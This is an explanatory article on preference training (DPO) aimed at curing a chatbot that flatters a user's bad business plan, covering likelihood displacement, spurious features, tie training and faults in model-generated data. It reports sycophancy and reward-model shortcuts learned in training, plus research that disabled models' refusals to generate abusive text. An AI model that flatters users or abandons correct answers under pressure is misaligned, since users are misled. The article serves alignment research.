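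So a developer can't expect a faithful copy just by setting $\beta$ to 1. But the formula does indicate the likely direction of the error when training is thorough and $\beta$ is low, which is a good reason to show the adviser some of the trained chatbot's replies as well as those in the training data. Castricato and colleagues chose a $\beta$ of 0.5, which they considered fairly large, to keep the rest of the model's behavior the same.

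### Why a rejected reply isn't enough

Training a chatbot on rejected replies alone doesn't shift probability to the best alternative. A developer might try it because the complaint describes only the fault, and lowering one reply's probability must raise others, since probabilities add up to 1.

When a training step lowers one option's probability, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other option was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The training step raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability, so the most likely one gains the most.

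Suppose the chatbot replies "What an amazing idea!" 70% of the time, "Check the lease first" 20% of the time, and "What a fantastic plan!" 10% of the time. The developer rejects only "What a fantastic plan!" If each reply is a single option, one large training step (with a step size of 1) changes the probabilities to about 83%, 14% and 2%. The warning about the lease becomes less likely, although the developer didn't reject it. The chatbot now flatters people 86% of the time, up from 80%.

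The effect is worse when the rejected reply was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single tokens to whole responses. So if a generator invents a gushing reply that the chatbot would never write, rejecting it can mostly reinforce the chatbot's ordinary flattery.

### When the chosen reply becomes less likely too

Adding a chosen reply does not necessarily solve this, because DPO can make the chosen reply less likely too. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' gains. Suppose the chosen reply's gain is −2, so it is about seven times less likely than before, and the rejected reply's gain is −8, so it is about 3,000 times less likely. The difference is 6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44, which looks like normal progress in the training log.

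Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It's harmless if the probability moves to replies that mean the same thing as the chosen one. To see where the probability goes, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely.

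They then trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most requests before this training, so for over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and some of the probability shifted to compliant responses.

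A developer could make the same mistake in the van example. If the chatbot is already frank most of the time, a judge will often compare two frank replies and reject the one that is slightly less clear. Training on enough of these pairs could bring the flattery back.

The researchers traced the problem to pairs that are similar inside the model. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes along the chosen response, and $H_l$ for the same sum along the rejected one. Their similarity score is

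$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

On a large preference dataset, groups of pairs with higher scores always caused more displacement. The number of characters that differed between the responses didn't predict displacement, so a light revision isn't necessarily risky just because most of the text stays the same. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more did not, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the pairs. For a complaint about a specific fault, a less wasteful precaution is to check that the rejected reply has the fault and the chosen one doesn't.

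*G-Zero* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. It trains models on open-ended tasks and keeps only the half of its pairs with the smaller differences, because large differences can teach superficial features. A good pair for the van complaint can address both concerns if the replies are alike in tone and length and only one mentions the lease.

Other remedies change the loss. The simplest adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. In Razin and colleagues' experiments this prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more. The APO-zero loss gives each response its own term:

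$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Once the rejected response is very unlikely, lowering its probability further barely changes the second term, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that this helps only if the chosen response is better than what the model already writes. If it's worse, they recommend a variant that lowers the probability of both responses.

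More recently, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explained in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* why DPO's penalty for drift doesn't prevent displacement. They proved that the DPO loss would be exactly the same if the penalty, which is meant to cover every possible response, covered only the responses in the data. For each of those responses, the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, so the penalty favors making both responses less likely, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

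Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability hasn't changed. In practice this makes $\beta$ larger for a response whose probability has fallen, which counteracts a further fall. In tests on Llama 3 8B, it reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

### Keeping the written feedback

All these methods train on the label without the reasons for it. Since 2025, several groups have tried to include the written feedback in training.

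Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback in front of the prompt and trained a model to produce the response that had earned it. They call the result a *feedback-conditional policy*. With $c$ for the feedback, the model learns

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a reviewer would give that feedback to that response. Bad responses are useful too, because the model learns which criticism goes with them. To get a good response, the developer puts praise in front of the prompt.

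The researchers tested this mainly on math, with feedback from GPT-5-nano. After a further stage in which the model practiced with praise in front of the prompt and received new feedback, it averaged 38.7% on five math tests. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares several numerical scores for each prompt, reached 38.4%. The model's accuracy also depended on the feedback placed in front of the prompt. On one of the tests, it was 68.5% with praise and 17.1% with harsh criticism.

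So the method roughly matched training on scores and gained a form of control, but it also has drawbacks. Praise for being concise made the responses shorter in every round until the researchers removed feedback about length. Feedback in the casual style of an ordinary user, which is how most complaints are written, gave results 2.5 points lower than feedback in a professional reviewer's style. The praise also has to stay in front of every prompt, and training was supposed to avoid that kind of overhead.

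Later methods use the feedback only during training. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for both its first answer and its revision mostly improved the revision. They therefore trained the model to give the revised answer on its first attempt, or to predict the critique. Both methods worked better than training on scores alone for puzzles, math and creative writing.

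Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't even need a revision. The model writes an answer and receives feedback on it. The same model then processes the answer again with the feedback in view, and training compares the two probabilities of each token $y_t$, with $f$ for the feedback:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

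Tokens that become less likely given the feedback are probably where the answer went wrong. This method reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and larger models benefited more.

This is the same kind of log ratio as in the two-policy result, but it should overshoot less. Training here aims to make the model without feedback match the model with feedback, and the ratio becomes zero when they agree. In the van example, training would stop at 70% blunt rejections, as with $\beta = 1$. But the target can move during training because the model with feedback is changing too.

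Unlike code and math problems, complaints about manner usually have no right answer. The closest evidence for such complaints comes from *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to imitate how people behave in conversations, stories and lessons. A judge wrote critiques, the model tried again with the critique in view, and training used both attempts. The method averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. GRPO was better on two of the tasks, playing literary characters and imitating students' math mistakes.

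The model must still interpret the complaint correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states that training a model on its own feedback-informed answers assumes those answers are at least as good as the ones it gives without feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that in methods like Hübotter and colleagues', whether this holds depends on how well the model can already interpret feedback. If the model misreads "Make it stop", keeping the adviser's exact words in the training data won't correct the mistake.

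## Accidental differences between the two responses

Suppose the chosen reply about the dog-grooming van mentions the lease, is forty words longer than the rejected one, and starts with "Unfortunately". The DPO loss falls if the model becomes more likely to mention leases, but also if it becomes more likely to write long replies or start them with "Unfortunately", neither of which the adviser asked for.

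A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the label but isn't part of the intent. Training on a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the shortcuts that reward models exploit.

### How well an accident predicts the label

Suppose one generator writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. The first generator's responses open with a criticism 80% of the time, and the second's do so 30% of the time. If you saw only the openings, the best way to guess which response was the chosen one would be to pick the one that opens with a criticism, and to toss a coin if both do or neither does.

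Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the accuracy of this strategy. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of the chosen responses and a share $q$ of the rejected ones, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p - q|}{2}$$

The proof takes two lines. Take the case where $p$ is at least as large as $q$. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does:

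$$\text{Accuracy} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

$$p - q = a - b$$

The second line holds because a pair in which both responses have the feature adds equally to $p$ and $q$. If $q$ is larger, the guesser picks the response without the feature, and the same argument applies.

At rates of 80% and 30%, the opening alone predicts 75% of the labels. A model could therefore rank many of the pairs correctly by learning to be harsh, without checking whether a plan's numbers add up. Honesty may predict the labels even better, but starting with a criticism is presumably much easier to learn than working out how many dogs it takes to pay for a van.

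The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the opening predicts 75% of the labels whether there are a thousand pairs or ten million.

Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are written independently, but the proof above doesn't use this assumption, so the formula also covers a reply and its revision. If the reviser doesn't change the opening, $p$ equals $q$ and the opening predicts nothing.

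An average over the whole dataset can hide a spurious feature. Suppose 70% of the chosen replies about shops use bullet points, compared with 30% of the rejected ones, and the figures are reversed for restaurants. With equal numbers of shops and restaurants, bullet points appear in half of the chosen replies and half of the rejected ones, so they seem harmless. But within each type of business, whether a reply uses them predicts its label 70% of the time, and the model can infer the type from the prompt. A developer should therefore compare chosen and rejected replies separately for each kind of prompt.

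### Data from two fixed generators

Using the same two generators throughout is a popular technique. In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the *delta learning hypothesis*, which holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. A developer can then skip the judge by having a large model write every chosen response and a small model from the same family write every rejected one, on the assumption that the large model's response is better.

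Curci and colleagues tested this using a dataset of responses written by many models and ranked by a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models, and did this for five pairs. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gained an average of 4.8 percentage points over four benchmarks when it trained on the original data. With the fixed pairs it lost an average of 0.14 points, and individual pairs ranged from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.7.

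This comparison changes two things at once, because the original data had both more generators and a judge. To separate their effects, the researchers built another dataset with nine generators and no judge. They sorted the generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows the average gain across seven benchmarks, in percentage points, for four other models.

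| Model trained | Fixed pairs | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.82 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Using more generators helped three of the four models, but most of the original data's advantage remained unexplained. The judge probably accounts for some of it. The nine-generator dataset was also only partly mixed, because top-tier models wrote only chosen responses and bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones.

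The fixed pairs contained shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original data the chosen response was longer in 55%. Two pairs of OLMo2 generators produced responses of almost equal length but still gave poor results. For one of these, the researchers trained a simple classifier on formatting alone, using features such as bold text and numbered lists in answers to math problems. It scored a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of generators, it always did.

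Nothing in the training logs indicated a problem. Models trained on fixed pairs ranked their training pairs correctly about 27% more often than models trained on the original data, even though they improved less on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues didn't test whether removing the shortcuts restored performance, so the evidence that shortcuts caused the poor results is indirect.

Pooling generators works by making each one's habits appear in both chosen and rejected responses. If a generator that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, bullet points stop predicting the label. But pooling can't remove a habit that correlates with quality across all the generators. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, the chosen responses will still be longer. Likewise, if a developer has ten models write both the flattering and the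 frank replies to business plans, and all ten become blunt when told to be frank, the chosen replies will still be blunter.

### A trait that no single pair shows

Differences in length and bullet points are visible, but a model can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in the training pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this for sycophantic agreement, which is close to the fault in the adviser's complaint.

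The researchers studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. In nearly half of its DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected to the answers in eleven different ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

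Training on only the fixed-pair data raised the rate to 35%. When the researchers kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Yet the data contained no examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. A judge found that 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance, so the chosen responses weren't more agreeable either.

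The generators did differ, with Qwen3-32B giving in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B in the same test. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on data from different pairs of generators, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the models' sycophancy. This fits the two-policy formula for the reward, which is also the logarithm of a ratio. Training on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that use both responses, including APO-zero, were at least as bad as DPO.

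Removing the worst 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy, even though the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior by removing 30,000. This suggests that a small part of the signal was in nearly every pair. Data that a judge had selected from a pool of 23 models did less than half as much damage as the full dataset.

These results come from a single test and models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but they suggest a possible problem for the van complaint. If a developer had a large, capable model write the frank replies and a small one write the flattering ones, the finished chatbot could criticize bad plans as requested but retract the criticism as soon as the user objected. Having one model write both replies avoids this particular mismatch.

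### Why more data doesn't help

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how spurious features enter a model. They analyze a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and they assume that training changes these scores only slightly.

Take two features, honesty, which matters, and length, which doesn't. For each pair, let $d_h$ be the honesty of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $d_\ell$ be the same difference for length. With only these two features, the general solution says that training changes the weight on length by

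$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_h^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_\ell] - \mathbb{E}[d_h d_\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[d_h]}{\mathbb{E}[d_h^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[d_h d_\ell]^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from a *mean difference*. If chosen responses are longer on average, $\mathbb{E}[d_\ell]$ is positive, and training pushes the model toward longer responses from the first step.

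The second term comes from a *correlation* between length and honesty, and it can matter even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Suppose half of the plans have obvious flaws, and for these the chosen response scores 3 points higher on honesty and is one unit longer. The other half have subtle flaws, and the chosen response scores only 1 point higher and is one unit shorter. The average difference in length is zero, but the formula gives $w_\ell = -1/\beta$, so the model learns to prefer short responses. This helps when the flaws are subtle and the two responses are hard to tell apart, and although it hurts when the flaws are obvious, the model can still rank those responses correctly.

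The two effects can cancel, for example if people label the pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model and care only about honesty. With synthetic labels, the corrected reply always wins, so a developer can't rely on the effects cancelling.

Everything in the formula is an average over the process that produces the pairs. More pairs from the same process give more precise estimates of those averages but don't change them. Moya and colleagues prove that the resulting error has one part that shrinks as the data grows and another that doesn't. They also trained a small neural network and tested it on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the wrong response. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the research, the network's accuracy was around 25% after both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

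A spurious feature does no harm as long as it keeps predicting quality. Near-scope examples such as the office cleaner's plan can keep the model from being harsh about sound plans, but they don't keep it from being harsh about flawed ones, because the chosen replies to flawed plans may all still be harsh.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training* as a remedy. A *tie* is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. For each tie, the developer flips a coin to decide which response to mark as chosen, then adds the tie to the ordinary pairs. The DPO loss stays the same.

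Here is a tie for the van plan:

- **Blunt:** "This loses $130 a day. The van costs $190 and six dogs bring in $60. You need nineteen dogs just to break even."
- **Warm:** "What a lovely idea, and you've clearly put some thought into it. As it stands, though, this loses $130 a day. The van costs $190 and six dogs bring in $60, so you need nineteen dogs just to break even."

Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but they do teach indifference. Write $m$ for the model's *margin* on the tie, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' gains. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

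$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m = 0$. If the model favors either response by a margin of 2, the loss is 1.13, because a confident preference raises the loss more when it is wrong than it lowers it when it is right. The replies are equally honest, so honesty doesn't affect the margin, and the model can reduce the loss only by giving less weight to tone.

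Training on ties means rejecting some good replies, which seems risky because training on pairs of refusals made refusals rarer in Razin and colleagues' experiment. However, a tie's two possible labels push the model in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel once the model is indifferent between the two replies. Nobody in these studies checked whether ties cause likelihood displacement, so a developer should still watch for it.

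In the simplified model, there is a formula for how much ties help. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $\lambda$ the average squared difference in a spurious feature within those pairs, and $s$ the same quantity within the ties. If the spurious features are unrelated to each other and vary equally, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)s}$$

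If ties make up 30% of the data, up to 70% of the weight can remain when they contrast no more than ordinary pairs, but at most 32% can remain when $s$ is five times $\lambda$. So the blunt reply in a tie should be very blunt and the warm one very warm.

The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, by having it choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and similar features determined which was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size also pointed to the better hotel almost every time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when these details still pointed to the better hotel, when they were uninformative, and when they pointed to the worse one.

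| Training data | Helpful | Uninformative | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The ties were only approximate, so the method doesn't require perfect equality, but it does need a way to find replies that are roughly equal. This was easy for hotels because the researchers had defined what made a hotel good. They leave open how to construct ties at scale for ordinary conversations.

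A developer who already suspects a particular feature can target it more directly by writing pairs that reverse its usual correlation with the chosen reply. In the van example, the chosen reply could be warm and mention the lease, while the rejected one is harsh and misses it. The blog post calls such pairs "aimed preferences". They reduce the spurious weight more per example than ties do, but only for features the developer has thought of. Ties can also reduce the weight on features nobody has named, if some of the tied replies happen to differ in them.

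### Choosing which ties to use

If a model already scores two replies equally, training on them as a tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to pick the most useful ties from a larger pool. They make each candidate by altering a chosen response in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as removing its emojis. They then train a model on the ordinary pairs and measure its margin on every candidate. They use the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, in a second training run that starts from scratch.

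They prove that this is the best rule for anyone who can see only the margins, at least for small amounts of tie data. The proof uses the simplified model and assumes that the differences within ties follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary data. Another rule, which takes more computation, estimates how each tie would change the model's overall reliance on spurious features. It can catch ties that would increase this reliance, but in language models it did no better than the margin rule.

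With 500 ties chosen by the margin rule, accuracy on misleading hotel details rose to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses after training on data in which safe responses usually had more emojis. When the test reversed this pattern, accuracy was 68.4% with ties chosen by the margin rule and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection grew to include nearly the whole pool.

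The margins could also help a developer find out what a model has learned. If a chatbot trained on the van pairs strongly favors the blunt reply in the tie above, it has learned harshness along with honesty.

### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets contain unintended ties, where the chosen response is no more correct than the rejected one. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) reports such ties in data used to teach models new facts. The chosen response to each question was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own, but the model often knew the fact already. In one dataset, 85% of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO made these correct answers less likely.

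Their method uses a judge to find the pairs in which both answers are right, then swaps the labels on those pairs. Let $p$ now be the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Each swapped pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. If 30 of 90 pairs contain a real error, the weight is 1/2. The 30 ordinary pairs push the model toward the reference style, and the 60 swapped pairs each push it away with half the force. The effects on style cancel, which leaves the difference in facts as the training signal.

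With the swapped labels, accuracy on questions about stories the model had studied rose from 56.2% to 59.2%, while ordinary DPO never got above 56.5%. A method that corrected only for length reached 57.3%, so length was only part of the problem. The effect was larger for facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Accuracy on these was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO, and 98.2% with the swapped labels, though this comes from a single run.

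The cancellation requires the style difference to be the same in every pair. It is also exact only at the start of training, and it removes only the mean difference. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that a correlation between style and facts can remain after the cancellation. Random labels don't require a uniform style difference, but they shrink the spurious weight instead of canceling its source.

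In an early version of the method, most of the pairs were swapped, so most of the training made the reference answers less likely, including the marker that ends each one. The model could no longer stop and repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end marker out of the loss.

For the business-plan complaint, a judge could look for pairs in which the original reply already names the flaw and the revision only changes the tone. A developer could swap those pairs or use them as ties. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned facts. Checking whether two answers agree on a footballer's team is usually easier than checking whether two replies are equally frank.

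### Who decides what is irrelevant

All of these methods require someone to decide which differences don't matter. The researchers decided in the hotel task, and a judge told to ignore format and length decided in the factual tasks. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a way to find and remove spurious features without labels for them, and reports better results than earlier methods. But if every chosen reply is both honest and blunt, we can't tell from the data alone whether the adviser wanted the bluntness.

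A judge's opinion that two replies are equally good may depend on a spurious feature. Asking someone to take more care helps, but according to author comments on the blog post, tie training can't go beyond the best judgment available. For this complaint, the adviser has the best judgment, so the developer should show the adviser a few proposed ties before generating thousands more.

The adviser might consider the blunt reply about the van better than the warm one, rather than tied with it. Both give the same figures, but the warm one starts with "What a lovely idea", and the adviser has watched clients remember the compliment, forget the arithmetic and sign the lease. If the developer had trained on the pair as a tie, the chatbot would have learned to treat the two replies as equally good, even though they differ in what the complaint was about.

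## Faults in data that a model writes and grades

The adviser can judge a few dozen pairs. A generator model writes the thousands of others, a judge model grades them, and often no person reads them. Even if both models interpret the complaint correctly, the data can have faults that change what the chatbot learns.

### The same few situations

A language model tends to answer an open request with the same few ideas. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that half of the 20,000 stories Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the prompt "write a story" contained lighthouses. A model asked to invent flawed business plans will probably repeat itself too, perhaps by writing thousands of plans for a coffee shop with too few customers. A chatbot trained on those plans might still be just as flattering about other kinds of business, such as ski rental.

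One cause of repetitive data is that the generator handles each request separately, without access to its earlier outputs. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) addresses this by having the model estimate how likely each of its ideas is, so that a filter can remove the obvious ones. The method then directs later batches toward gaps left by earlier ones.

Asking for many examples in one request also lets the model see its earlier ideas, but it can distort correlations in the data. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had models answer survey questions as 2,000 people from the European Social Survey. When each request covered ten people instead of one, earlier answers influenced later ones, and the error in the correlations between answers rose by about half for one model and more than doubled for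 another. With business plans, if the first few ambitious plans in a batch are hopeless, the rest might follow the pattern, and ambition would become a spurious feature.

Unusual requests also help make the data more varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The poems were repetitive for common forms and topics, but their diversity approached that of human poems when the prompt was rare or strange. A request for "a goat-yoga studio in a town that bans livestock" should produce more variety than a request for "a flawed plan".

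### Listing the situations in advance

A developer can get unusual requests systematically from a taxonomy, an organized list of the situations that the data should cover. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) based its taxonomy on the 724 subjects in China's catalog of undergraduate degrees. GPT-4 proposed types of question for each subject, refined the descriptions and then wrote the prompts. It also checked that a language model could do each task and that each prompt was complete, since models sometimes ask for a summary of an article without including the article.

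To get varied responses, the researchers had 65 models answer every prompt, sorted the answers into five clusters and kept one from each. GPT-4 then scored pairs of answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It saw each pair in both orders because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. On a sample of 300 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with three human annotators 79% to 89% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time.

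Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.45 on a Chinese benchmark judged by GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 19,840 of these examples, compared with 4.88 after fine-tuning on a dataset of 3.6 million examples. Coverage may not fully explain the difference, and Jin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their data works so well.

For the business-plan complaint, a list of 20 types of business, 10 fatal flaws, 5 levels of personal risk and 4 ways of asking for an opinion would give 4,000 combinations. But *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that a handmade list limits the data to what its designer anticipated, while the most useful examples are often rare and difficult. The adviser has watched real plans fail and could probably name flaws that the developer would miss.

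The instructions for each prompt can also include explicit criteria. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model favors responses that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Its prompt template had a slot for the category of problem and required an everyday situation and realistic typing, including occasional typos. It also required the model to plan the scenario before writing the conversation.

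From 3,600 candidate conversations, the researchers kept the 360 that most often led another model to misbehave, and they note that the resulting set doesn't represent realistic use. This selection suits a stress test, but in training data it could defeat the purpose of the taxonomy by keeping only the kinds of plan that get the most flattery.

### Users who write too well

Simulated users write differently from real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on conversations with a search system, simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real users averaged 12.8. The researchers tried asking for short messages and putting real ones in the prompt, but a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still tell which was which at least 85% of the time. The gap closed only when they changed the simulator's weights.

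Instructions can fix the most obvious faults in model-written data. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a test for mental health chatbots, early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. When instructed to end the conversation if it stopped being useful, many left in apparent frustration.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that simulated users provide more specific information than real customers, which creates an "easy mode" for the system under test. The dog-grooming prompt has this fault because it gives the van's daily cost, the number of dogs and the profit on each one. A real client might write, "thinking of getting a dog grooming van, good idea??" A chatbot trained only on complete plans gets no practice in asking for missing numbers.

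One remedy is to rewrite the user messages. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) has a model make tidy messages messy without changing the underlying task. A rewriter could bury the cost of the lease in a story about the user's poodle, and the original label would still be right. If the rewriter leaves out the cost, the best reply would ask for it, so the pair needs a new chosen response.

### Bad replies that are too bad

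Generated examples of the fault can also be unrealistic. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models turn neutral or negative sentences into abusive ones, to produce data for training models to rewrite abusive text politely. They first altered the language models internally so that the models wouldn't refuse. Training on examples from people gave a combined score of 0.481 for politeness, fluency and preserving the meaning, while training on the synthetic examples gave between 0.322 and 0.459.

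The researchers blame a narrow vocabulary. One generator used the same swear word more than 15,000 times, compared with fewer than 2,700 times in the human data. Vocabulary is only part of the explanation, because a synthetic dataset with 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, led to a score of just 0.338. Its generator had added abuse to reviews that were already negative, which often distorted their meaning.

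An exaggerated reply to the van plan might be, "This is the greatest business idea in history!" The chatbot's actual flattery is closer to "Promising idea, and people love their pets!" *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models quickly learn to avoid obvious errors but learn more from plausible ones. Its evidence comes from reasoning problems, but plausible flattery is also preferable here because rejecting a reply that the chatbot would never write can reinforce its ordinary flattery.

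The safest source of bad replies is the chatbot itself. If it shows the fault too rarely, the developer can describe its real failures and have a generator imitate them. *CORRECT* (2025) did this for errors by groups of AI agents. Expert labelers mistook 47% of the synthetic failures for real ones and correctly identified only 42% of the real ones. The adviser's collection might include replies that call a fatal flaw "a small detail" or promise that passion will make up for it.

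A developer can also search for unrealistic replies automatically. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a study of training data for search engines, grouped real and generated texts by similarity and found strong template patterns in the groups that contained only generated texts. The developer can likewise group the generated flattery with the chatbot's real flattery and check any group that has no real replies.

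### Refusals and softened faults

Some generators won't write the bad reply at all. *ToxiGAN* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant to write openly toxic text, or failed to, even with prompts designed to elicit it.

An outright refusal is easy to detect. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite hate speech because it refused less often than GPT-4o, and retried refused requests with more detailed instructions. Discarding those requests would be simpler, but it would probably remove many of the most serious cases.

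A generator may write a milder fault than it was asked for, which is harder to notice. Asked to flatter the van plan, it may write, "What a fun idea! You might want to double-check the lease, though." If that becomes the rejected reply, both replies mention the lease, and training on the pair mostly teaches the model about tone.

Giving a model a detailed role may produce more convincing flattery than telling it to write a bad answer. Sharma and colleagues told a model that its purpose was "maximum validation" and that hedging would mean abandoning users who needed support. They used this role only to select test prompts and didn't compare it with a plain instruction, so a developer would still have to check that the replies flatter the user.

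### Pairs that don't match their labels

When a developer tells a generator to write a better reply and a worse one, the labels come from the instructions, and the replies may not match them. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) steered customer-service agents toward good, acceptable or bad performance on criteria such as friendliness, then paired conversations from different levels. Human reviewers compared 150 unfiltered pairs, and the majority agreed with the intended label for only 73% of them.

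The researchers then had a small model judge each pair and discarded the pairs whose label it disagreed with. This removed 36 pairs, and people had agreed with the label on only 14 of them. Among the remaining pairs, people's agreement with the label rose to 84%. The process cost $23.63 for 1,000 pairs, including a later filter and new attempts at rejected pairs.

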